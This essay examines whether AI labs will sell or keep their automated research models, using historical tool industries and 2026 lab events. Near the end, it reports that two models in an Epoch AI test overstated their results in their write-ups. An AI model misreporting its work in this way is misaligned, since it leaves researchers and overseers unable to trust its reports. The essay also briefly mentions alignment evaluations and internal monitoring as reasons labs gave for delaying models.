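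If customers learn little from using the model, the developer shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If they learn more, it keeps the fee high but shares less, so that leaving is harder. If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, and can then share more because experience keeps the customer loyal. A lab therefore has a reason to sell its automated researcher cheaply at first if customers need months to learn to use it well. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee.

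This model is more useful for working out the terms of a sale than for deciding whether to sell, because in the model the developer has no internal use for its AI, the AI doesn't improve between periods, and the customer never becomes a rival developer.

### Too valuable to sell

Some advantages are worth less when more people have them. If one trading firm can predict how share prices will respond to a company's accounts, it can buy before they move. If five firms can, competition removes much of the profit, and together they may earn less than the one firm did. In the licensing table, total profit likewise falls from 36 to 32 when a second firm enters. A lab whose automated researcher is good at finding ways to predict prices could earn more by trading on them itself than by selling the researcher to trading firms, provided it can also trade well.

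Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* applies similar reasoning to software. It argues that one or two labs with a long lead should sell access to their models at a high markup, while labs that are tied should concentrate on products. A lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older ones. The essay puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the last group.

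The advice for a lab with a long lead is consistent with the licensing rule, under which a sole owner never sells to a competitor, because the advice concerns customers who don't compete with the lab. A sole owner can charge hospitals and chip designers a high price without creating competition for itself. If it also wants to sell medical software, licensing its researcher to other makers of medical software is a worse deal. A lab therefore has more reason to keep its researcher to itself the more industries it plans to enter.

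Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect labs to enter many of the markets for products built on their models. They argue that competition will push the price of running a model towards the cost of producing each extra token, because the leading models are similar and customers can switch easily. They expect investment in AI infrastructure to reach $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a net margin of 5% would take revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. They therefore think lasting profits are more likely to come from products such as software that holds a company's working knowledge, or AI agents sold as "digital workers".

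A lab that sells a digital worker to do research for a hospital is still selling a research service, so moving into products isn't the same as hoarding. But it gives the lab a product of its own to protect. In Besanson's model, a higher margin on that product gives the lab more reason to degrade rivals' access, and in the licensing model, firms that sell products have more to lose from licensing. Narayanan and Kapur mention AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that frontier labs will let their API businesses decay to protect higher-margin products. Other firms could then still hire the lab's digital workers, but would find it harder to rent the underlying model and build something different.

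Narayanan and Kapur also assume that the frontier will stay competitive, and they think it highly implausible that one lab will suddenly pull ahead through self-improvement. If they are wrong, profit per token may matter much less to the leading lab.

### What pushes labs back towards selling

Discoveries bring in no money until the lab turns them into something it can sell. If each unit of compute in the earlier example costs 8 a year to run, the 100 units cost 800. Selling 50 of them brings in 500, so the lab has to raise 300 from investors, while a lab that keeps everything has to raise all 800. Big Technology says that withholding the best models would probably demolish the labs' API revenue, a serious concern for companies preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also publicly rejected the idea, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

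Competition from other sellers lowers the price a lab can charge, but it also means that refusing to sell no longer protects the lab's lead. Suppose the lab in the example is far ahead and could charge 14 a unit, but loses 10 through its reduced lead on each unit it sells. It gains a net 4 a unit and keeps 80 units. If another lab then offers an equally good researcher, the price might fall to 7, but selling no longer reduces the first lab's lead, because rivals can buy elsewhere. The first lab now gains the full 7, so it sells more and keeps 65 units. If further competition pushes the price down to 2, it keeps 90. Arora and Fosfuri's simulations show a similar pattern when licences are costly to arrange. Each technology owner sells more licences as the number of owners rises from a low level, then fewer once competition has made the product market unprofitable.

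The number of possible uses also favours selling. A lab may have excellent ideas for its first 10,000 copies and mediocre ones for its last 10,000, while a factory has a problem that a hundred copies could solve in a week. The lab won't usually know about that problem, and the factory has no reason to describe it to a company that doesn't sell research. A lab could start businesses in a few large industries, such as finance or medicine, but it would struggle to start them in thousands of small ones.

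A lab can also learn what its automated researcher does badly by selling it. Teece argues that innovators whose technology is easy to copy need close contact with users while the best design is still uncertain, because committing early to the wrong one can ruin them. Automated research seems to be at that stage, and a lab that tests its system only on AI research might not notice that the system handles messy laboratory data badly. But the lab can get some of this feedback from a few chosen partners or from customers of a weaker model, so the need for feedback is a stronger reason for limited sales than for selling the best system to everyone.

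## Were earlier research tools kept in-house or sold by specialists?

Companies have often built tools for their own work and then had to decide whether to let outsiders use them. Lathes, chemical processes and chip-design software couldn't do research on their own, but they made their owners better at designing and making things. Most such tools eventually reached outside buyers, after anywhere from months to decades.

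### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, that cuts metal into precise shapes, often to make parts for other machines. In the early nineteenth-century United States, firms that needed one often built it themselves. For example, a mechanic in a textile mill might build a lathe for the mill's own use (McDougall 1966, *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*). Specialists had too few customers within reach, because until about 1840 machinery cost so much to transport that each producer served a small area and made many kinds of machine (Rosenberg 1963, *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*). Railways then cut freight costs, and many producers began to concentrate on a narrow range.

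Different industries also needed the same tools. Rosenberg called this technological convergence, and *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies the idea to computing. For example, toolmakers developed new turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a rotating head, to shape the hubs of bicycle wheels. Locomotive builders then used them to make crankpins. A toolmaker could therefore use what it had learned from one industry to sell tools to another.

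The Rhode Island company Brown and Sharpe both used and sold its tools. It made sewing machines under licence, and *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) traces the company's most important tools to problems in production. During the Civil War, the head of a nearby musket factory asked Joseph Brown for turret lathes, which Brown and Sharpe also needed for its sewing machines. In the 1870s, the head of the sewing machine department persuaded Brown that other firms would want a machine for grinding metal to shape.

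Selling tools remained a sideline for Brown and Sharpe for decades. McDougall found that the company's sewing machines were worth more than its machine tool shipments until 1885, and that tools first made up more than half its sales in 1898. The company also sold to competitors. From 1900 to 1904 it shipped 649 machines to other machine tool companies and 253 to makers of sewing and shoe machines, although some of the toolmakers may have been buying for others. Brown and Sharpe made less than 3% of the country's machine tools in 1900, so a rival it turned away could have gone to another supplier. The licensing rule favours selling in that situation.

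Specialists also gradually took over most of the inventing. Thomson checked which firms stood to use a sample of lathe patents. The share belonging to firms that sold machine tools rose from 26% in 1846–65 to 69% in 1910–21. The rest belonged to firms that invented lathes to make their own products, including General Electric and Singer.

Brown and Sharpe's knowledge also spread through its staff. Thomson identified 106 prominent workers, of whom almost 70% left for other firms, and 38% of those who left founded new ones. One of them, Charles Norton, had developed the company's grinding machines and went on to make heavier ones that suited car production. Brown and Sharpe often complained that other firms hired away its workers. But the firms its former workers went to were also good customers, and accounted for 8% of its domestic machine sales in 1902.

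Growing markets may not explain the early inventions. In *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America*, Trebat points out that inventors had developed most of the basic machines by 1850, before the United States had a mass market for what the machines produced. Trebat argues that the US War Department, which wanted better ways to make firearms, backed the early inventions and spread the methods to other manufacturers. Most of the specialist toolmakers came later, so both explanations can be right. The government may have paid for much of the knowledge that private firms later sold.

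### Chemical processes

An oil refinery or a plastics plant runs on a process, a sequence of reactions under chosen conditions. The large oil and chemical companies invented most of the major processes, but other firms specialised in designing plants and licensing processes to anyone who wanted to build one. *Implications for Energy Innovation from the Chemical Industry* (Arora and Gambardella, 2011) reports that these specialised engineering firms designed almost three-quarters of the world's new chemical plants in the 1980s and granted about 35% of process licences. The shares had been similar in the early 1960s.

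Universal Oil Products, one of the most successful specialists, owed its start partly to a competitor's high prices. In 1909–10 William Burton, a scientist at Standard Oil, developed the first commercially successful way of "cracking" heavy oil into petrol. Standard Oil was reluctant to invest in it. After an antitrust suit broke up the company in 1911, one of the pieces, Standard Oil of Indiana, used the process and licensed it to other refiners. It charged so much that other firms, including the one later called Universal Oil Products, developed alternatives. Universal became a leading supplier of refining technology to companies that didn't want to depend on Standard Oil.

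The engineering firms rarely invented radically new processes. They were better at improving existing ones, because working for many clients gave them more experience than any single chemical company had. They granted a larger share of the licences that went to small firms and firms in developing countries, which often lacked the skills to design a plant. Once these buyers could get a process from a specialist, chemical companies had less to gain by withholding their own, and many began to license too.

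Patents made selling safer. A chemical patent can define an invention precisely, through formulas and operating conditions, so the owner can license it and still sue anyone who copies it without paying. American antitrust policy also pushed some large companies to sell after the Second World War. DuPont, for instance, licensed nylon to a joint venture of its competitor Monsanto in 1951.

### Chip-design software

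Chip-design software turns an engineer's description of what a chip should do into a layout of its circuits, then checks the layout for errors. In the 1960s and 1970s, large electronics companies such as IBM wrote much of their own. Independent vendors, including Daisy Systems and Mentor Graphics, appeared in the early 1980s. Synopsys, now one of the two largest, began in 1986 with engineers who had developed its first product at General Electric. Cadence, the other, formed in 1988 when two software firms merged.

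By then chips were too complicated to lay out by hand, and companies' in-house groups were all solving much the same problems. A vendor could spread the cost of that work over the whole industry. New companies that designed chips but owned no factories also needed tools, and few could afford a large software group to build them. The vendors didn't sell chips, so customers had little reason to fear them as competitors. The software ran on the customers' computers, which kept the designs private. Even so, some of the largest chipmakers, including IBM and Intel, kept developing their own tools alongside those they bought.

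### Trading research and Google's chips

Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses computers to find patterns in market prices and trade on them. Its most famous fund, Medallion, stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, and by 2005 it had returned the remaining outsiders' money. Since then it has invested almost entirely for the firm's owners and employees. Renaissance's own purchases move the price, which limits how much it can make from a pattern even when nobody else knows about it, so it restricts the size of the fund and pays out profits.

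In 2005 Renaissance opened another fund, for outside investors, which holds shares for longer and can take in far more money than Medallion, its in-house fund. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained about 76%, while the fund for outsiders lost around a fifth. Renaissance thus keeps its best research for itself and sells access to something weaker, and an AI lab might do the same with its models.

Google kept its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to itself for about three years. It started using them in its data centres in 2015, announced them in 2016 and began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. Google designed the chips because it was concerned that running its own features, such as speech recognition, on ordinary processors would require far more data centres. Renting them out later brought in revenue from a design it had already paid for.

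Google now rents these chips even to Anthropic, a competing AI developer, which announced plans in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. Refusing would probably not have held Anthropic back much, since it could also rent chips made by Nvidia and Amazon. Google also had less reason to refuse because it owned a stake in Anthropic.

### Forced sharing

Governments have sometimes made owners share their technology. The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and did research at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The US government sued Bell for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The 1956 consent decree that settled the case required Bell to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones.

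*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on Bell's work after the decree. New patents cite the earlier ones they draw on, so the study compared citations to Bell's patents over the next five years with citations to closely matched patents from other owners. The matched patents provided an estimate of what would have happened without the decree. Free licensing increased follow-on inventions by 17%, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

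In the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues find that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still owned the telephone network and bought equipment mainly from its own manufacturing arm, so a rival with free use of its patents had few customers. Similarly, a government that forced the leading lab to share its automated researcher might help hospitals and drug companies much more than competing labs, if those labs lacked the compute to catch up.

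The decree covered inventions that Bell had already made. An earlier American programme forced companies to share future inventions, and was less successful. During the Second World War, the United States faced the loss of nearly 90% of the world's supply of natural rubber. The government organised rubber companies, chemical companies and university researchers to develop synthetic rubber, and required them to exchange what they learned. Arora and Gambardella report that annual production rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to nearly 850,000 in 1945.

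But the companies had less reason to look for new ideas when their rivals would get them too. Some kept separate research groups outside the programme, and many of the major advances of the period came from outside it. The sharing rule worked well for expanding production with a known method but badly for finding new methods. Labs under a similar rule might be willing to share an automated researcher they already have, while moving their work on the next one to projects the rule doesn't cover.

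### Would the same conditions favour selling an AI researcher?

Tools sold well when many buyers had similar needs. An automated researcher meets this condition, because one model can write code and analyse data for a hospital, a chip designer and a bank. The historian John K. Brown found that buyers of machine tools, locomotives and steam engines had so much influence over the designs that makers could never fully standardise them. Buyers' differing demands should be less of a problem for an AI system, because each customer can adapt it with instructions and its own data.

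Arora and Gambardella cite work showing that technology specialists benefit much more when a market gains buyers than when existing buyers get bigger. Thousands of firms could use help with ordinary research, but only a few train frontier models. A tool useful only for frontier training therefore has few potential buyers, and almost all of them are the owner's rivals. This is a reason to expect labs to sell general research ability more readily than their most specialised training tools.

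High fixed costs also encouraged selling, since every extra customer helped pay for the design. The same should be true of frontier models. However, a chip-design vendor can supply another copy of its software for almost nothing, while each automated researcher a lab rents out takes compute from the lab's own work. Google's TPUs are a better comparison, because Google can't use a chip while a customer is renting it.

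Privacy is harder to provide with an automated researcher than with most earlier tools. A manufacturer could put a lathe in its own workshop, and a chip company could run design software on its own machines, but an API customer has to send its data to the lab. Chemical companies accepted something similar when they hired engineering firms that also worked for their competitors, but those firms mostly didn't make chemicals themselves. A drug company may be less willing to share its data with a lab that plans to develop drugs.

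The lab has secrets to protect too. Chemical firms could sell their processes partly because strong patents protected them. Arora and Gambardella argue that patents work less well for inventions that nobody can describe in precise, general terms. Many improvements in AI training are probably like this, and a lab would struggle to prove that a rival had used one inside its own data centre. Labs therefore have to rely more on secrecy than chemical firms did.

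The engineering firms and chip-design vendors rarely competed with their customers. An independent firm could design refineries without owning one. Frontier AI has no such separate group of specialists, because a firm that wanted to sell a frontier automated researcher would first have to train a frontier model or get the weights of one, which would bring it close to being a frontier lab itself.

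If the leading lab withholds its automated researcher, customers will look for another supplier, as independent refiners did when they turned to Universal Oil Products. The second-best lab could then gain a large business if its system is good enough. The refiners' alternative worked because others could reinvent cracking technology within a few years and Standard Oil's process didn't improve itself in the meantime.

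Renaissance kept its trading research in-house because the profits would have disappeared if others had used it. Renting an automated AI researcher to a rival lab would carry a similar risk, but renting one to a hospital would be more like selling a machine tool.

Rapid change in a technology is another reason to keep it inside one company. The Tuck School of Business's *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry* advises firms in fast-changing industries to keep design, manufacturing and marketing together, because a new technology may require changes to all three at once. AI research changes at least as quickly as microchips. If a lab's training methods, chips and automated researchers depend on one another, the lab may find it easier to improve them together than to buy or sell them separately.

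Business historians disagree about why companies integrate or split up. Alfred Chandler argued that the telegraph and the railway helped large firms coordinate more of their work internally. Langlois (2019), in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, attributes the later shift towards specialist suppliers mainly to economic growth, globalisation and a wider base of technical knowledge, and less to digital technology. Past Speaks' *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration* (2025) predicts with moderately high confidence that AI will lead companies in most industries to buy more from outside. It makes an exception for providers of AI infrastructure, because their advantages in data and learning compound. A hospital, for example, may come to rely on many outside suppliers of AI while those suppliers become more integrated.

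### Tools that help to build their successors

Few earlier tools could improve themselves as directly as an automated AI researcher might. Machine tools could to some extent, because a more accurate machine could cut more accurate parts for the next one, and Brown and Sharpe used its own products to make more of them. But people still had to invent the improvements, and those people often left. The company's tools didn't give it a growing lead, and in 1900 it was still one maker among many.

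Chip-design software is the closest precedent for automated AI researchers. Engineers use it to design faster processors, and the software then runs faster on those processors, which helps engineers design the next generation. This cycle has continued for decades without one firm taking over the industry. Engineers still make many of the important decisions, each new chip has to be made in a factory, and a full cycle usually takes years. The gains are also divided among the companies that write the software, design the chips and manufacture them.

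A chip-design software vendor gives up little by selling its best tools, because it has no chips of its own to improve. A lab with an automated researcher, however, could control nearly the whole cycle of finding improvements, training better models and using them for more research. If the researcher found a better training method, the lab could start testing it the same day and use the resulting model for further research without waiting for a new factory. It would still need compute, and large training runs take months, but it could use some improvements much sooner. The lab may therefore benefit more from its automated researcher than any outside customer would.

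Much of Brown and Sharpe's knowledge spread through employees who left, and automation could also close that route. If automated researchers make more of the discoveries and fewer employees understand them, departing staff will have less to pass on. Past rates of spread may therefore overstate how quickly rivals would learn from a lab that kept its automated researcher in-house.

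## What do AI labs keep and what do they sell in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to some of the world's best AI models, but each also has better models that no customer can use. Sales leave evidence such as prices, release dates and revenue. Outsiders know less about how the labs use their models internally, and much of what they do know comes from the labs themselves or from anonymous employees.

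### Inside OpenAI's research organisation

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built its automated "research intern", it also published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps. Before June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours for each day a person worked. This is possible because one researcher can run several agents at once.

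*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each day a human works. But OpenAI counted running time, so an agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full workday to the total even if nothing goes wrong.

By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices it charges API customers. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. Another company could buy the same amount of agent time at those prices, though perhaps not from the same models. OpenAI pays only what the agents cost to run, but gives up whatever it could have earned by renting the chips to customers.

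The agents still need a lot of help. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Researchers also delegated very little high-level planning to the agents. They ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also gained a lot of compute, so the agents may not explain all of the increase. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than these figures might suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

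OpenAI's customers can rent coding agents too, so heavy internal use doesn't prove that the company is keeping them to itself. Its response to the August restrictions on Astra is better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI moved most of the freed chips to work on other models within a week, so its researchers seem to have had other uses waiting. This may be because the next-best internal project was worth more to OpenAI than what customers would pay to use the chips, or because moving chips from research to customers takes longer than a week.

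### One model ahead

A lab's staff can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Two days after OpenAI began to release Astra, Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". According to the post, Astra made the team so productive that it moved some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to the company's 2026 developer conference. Sottiaux was also promoting a product, and nobody outside OpenAI can verify the six-month figure.

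Customers who got Astra that week were soon behind OpenAI's internal models again. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It used a next-generation model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", with about 10,000 agents working at once. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers, made with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model also helped to prove hundreds of other results.

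In these cases the labs gave away the result and kept the system that produced it. Publishing a proof about prime numbers advertises what a lab's models can do without helping a rival train a better one. The lab would lose much more by publishing a new training method, because rivals could use it.

Labs also use their models to make their own computing cheaper. Liberty cites OpenAI's account of how its models helped design a chip called Jalapeño. Codex, using Astra, later wrote code to run parts of an AI model on the chip, and its code ran those parts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude models write the large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase.

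### Models too dangerous to sell

By late 2026 some employees wanted their labs to stop releasing frontier models. Mills, a reporter at Axios, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People at the two labs were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the labs should stop training new ones.

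One suggestion was that companies keep their strongest models inside and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and office work. A customer could get a finished analysis but couldn't direct the underlying model. The products would look to customers rather like Drexler's collection of services, but one or two companies would own the system behind all of them.

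These were only debates, and the anonymous employees may not represent their colleagues. Some of these employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, so they evidently felt commercial pressure to release the models. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

In an October interview with Politico, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) is a condensed Chinese version of the interview.

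Anthropic went further in November, though in August it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests. The company also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

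Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A lab that cared only about its lead would have kept the model from customers and used it freely itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

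Whatever its motives, if Anthropic lets its own staff use a new model, even under limits, while its filters aren't ready for the public, its researchers have a tool that nobody else can buy. A long pause on sales could therefore widen the gap between insiders and customers even if nobody planned it. Anthropic can prevent this only by limiting its own use too, which it has begun to do. It will experiment with a two-week wait before using new frontier models to develop their successors.

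### What researchers expected in 2025

The interview study by Field and colleagues shows what AI researchers thought about internal use in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

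Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. A smaller share, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer, expected AI companies to keep models that could meaningfully speed up AI research internal. Four expected companies to release such models publicly, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company.

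The two figures differ because the first is about a trend and the second is about an outcome. Someone who expects labs to hold back more of their best systems each year while still selling weaker versions would be among the 17 but not necessarily among the 10. The first figure also covers systems that governments reserve for themselves, and its denominator includes the five people who gave no clear answer to the deployment question. Even if the 17 included all 10 and all six people with mixed answers, at least one of the 17 must have given no clear answer or expected public release.

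Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews contained each argument.

| Why labs would keep the models | Interviews | Why labs would release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing them helps competitors | 12 | Labs need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Compute is limited | 10 | Governments may intervene | 7 |
| Others could misuse, copy or distil them | 6 | Some labs' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
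| | | Customers have valuable specialised uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

Interviewees mentioned reasons to keep the models 28 times and reasons to release them 30 times. As a group, they therefore knew the arguments on both sides, and those who expected internal use may have found competition and scarce compute more persuasive. One interviewee reckoned that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A customer would have to pay about ten times the cost of the compute to match that. A startup founder thought that researchers overrate secrecy, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion or so each year and need growing revenue to persuade investors.

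The sample is small and was more likely to include people who had thought a lot about self-improving AI. A single author devised the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. So the study is more useful as a list of arguments than as an estimate of what the field believes.

Competitive advantage ranked first among the arguments in the 2025 interviews, and only six interviews mentioned security or the spread of dangerous abilities. When OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026, they said the reason was safety. Labs have a motive to give a respectable reason in public, but Anthropic's limits on its own staff are hard to explain by competition alone.

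### What anyone can buy

The models on sale are still very good. On 17 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its overall index. Both had gone on sale that month. Customers can use such models through an API or coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An outside AI team can therefore rent much the same kind of help that OpenAI's researchers use every day, though it will be about one model behind.

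A lab that stopped selling its models would lose a lot of revenue. In a securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune covered, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such obligations can delay a model for some months, but it would need extraordinary support from investors to withdraw from the market.

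OpenAI's executives say they want to sell. Simo argues in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI will be whichever company turns frontier research into products that people find useful. Altman had already rejected the idea of keeping the best models off the market when he warned in August 2026 that too few people might come to control AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). In the October interview, he said it would be unacceptable for a single San Francisco lab to control the technology and hand out its benefits, an approach he attributed to Anthropic. That description doesn't fit well with Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly sales.

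Altman also said in that interview that OpenAI's best unreleased model was much stronger than any Chinese company's best model. This is consistent with the promise to share, since a lab can oppose a permanent monopoly and still use each model first. But Altman's statements give customers little idea of how long they will wait, or whether they will ever get the version that OpenAI's own researchers use.

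Some companies sell systems built specifically for research. In February 2025, OpenAI began selling "deep research", an agent that searches the web and writes reports with references, to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, and it soon added the agent to the $20 plan. Edison Scientific, a specialist company, launched Kosmos in November 2025 at $200 a run. Given a dataset and a research goal, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours reading papers, analysing the data and writing up what it finds. Scientists who checked a sample of statements in its reports judged about 79% of them accurate, according to the company's paper *Kosmos* (2025). A university group can afford many runs at $200 each, but it also has to pay people to check the reports for errors.

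These products mainly serve sciences such as biology. Google's research agent AlphaEvolve does work closer to that of an AI lab. It proposes changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that score best. When Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, Google had already used it to schedule jobs in its data centres, simplify part of a chip and speed up the training of its Gemini models. The scheduling method alone had been recovering about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources for more than a year. In December 2025 Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers, who can use it on their own problems but don't get the improvements it made to Google's data centres.

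A buyer who wants new ideas about training will probably be disappointed with the general models. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method wasn't new to them.

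So in October the public could buy AI that was capable at research engineering but poor at research science. The result also weakens the case that labs were already selling their most valuable ability. The labs may have had nothing much better to withhold, or may have had something better only in models that Epoch AI couldn't test. OpenAI's own figures support the first explanation up to August, because they show that its researchers still did nearly all the high-level planning. The figures give little evidence about the models behind the autumn's mathematical proofs.

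### Sales with conditions

Labs often sell a model but forbid customers to use it to compete with them. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models, without Anthropic's approval. Google has a similar rule for its Gemini API. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, labs are using these clauses to try to collect the rent while avoiding the 4 units of lost lead.

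The clauses restrict what a customer does, not who the customer is. Meta develops its own frontier models but spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to a New York Times story that Liberty cites. If a Meta engineer uses Claude to fix a shopping feature on Instagram, Anthropic loses nothing. If the same engineer uses it to find a fault in the software that trains Meta's models, Claude is helping to build a competing model. The two requests may look very similar to Anthropic, which would have to read a lot of Meta's private code to tell them apart.

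Labs can also cut off a rival's access to their models. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems is standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The loss can't have hurt OpenAI's research much, since it had strong models of its own, but a smaller lab that depended on Claude would have been hurt more.

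Companies that build products on the labs' models have been more exposed to losing access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding software. OpenAI also cut access for Cursor, another maker of coding software, after SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, bought it. The investor Tunguz writes that OpenAI ended Cursor's access on 12 November 2026, citing earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Only about 5% of Cursor's traffic went to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude on the same day.

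Cursor's experience resembles that of the petrol refiners who turned to another supplier. Exclusion would hurt much more if one lab were far ahead.

A lab can also limit a model to customers it chooses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. These organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Its successor, Mythos 5, is also available only through the programme, according to Tunguz. The public can buy a related model, Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic launched it with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

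Glasswing is a programme for defending software, and its partners don't get a general licence to do AI research with Mythos. Still, it shows that a lab can earn money and goodwill from its strongest model without opening it to everyone. OpenAI borrowed the approach for Astra, which it first offered only to businesses so that they could fix their own security weaknesses (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Both companies chose their first customers for security reasons, but they could use the same selection process to favour customers who pay well or don't compete with them.

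Labs can even publish a model's weights and still keep their training techniques secret. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that it had trained them using only publicly known components. In his view, this let OpenAI publish a useful model without giving away the techniques behind its best ones (Fortune, 2025). Anyone could download and run the models for free, but a rival that studied them would learn little about how to build a better one.

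Even developers that publish their weights have begun to exclude some buyers. Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released a small model in August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Two days later it published its flagship, GLM-5.3, but required hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before selling access to it.

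### How long customers wait

Labs seldom say when their staff first used a model, so outsiders can usually establish only a minimum delay between internal use and release. The table also includes cases where the known delay is between the first customers getting access and everyone else getting it.

| System | First known use | First outside access | General sale | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
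| GPT-4 | In house for six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| AlphaEvolve | In Google's data centres by May 2024 | Selected cloud customers, December 2025 | None at that point | At least 18 months |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | Not public | Mythos Preview for partners, April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 2 months from partners to public |
| GPT-5.6 | Not public | Approved customers, 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days from partners to public |
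| GPT-6 Astra | Experiments under way by 20 July 2026 | Businesses, 3 September 2026 | Later in the phased release | At least 45 days |

The Astra estimate combines OpenAI's figures on its research computing with the date the phased release began. Experimenting on a model isn't quite the same as using it for daily work, so researchers may have started using Astra after 20 July. They may also have started earlier, because the 20 July date comes from a safety shutdown, not the start of the project. Sottiaux's claim that Astra moved plans forward by half a year suggests that some staff had it for more than a few weeks.

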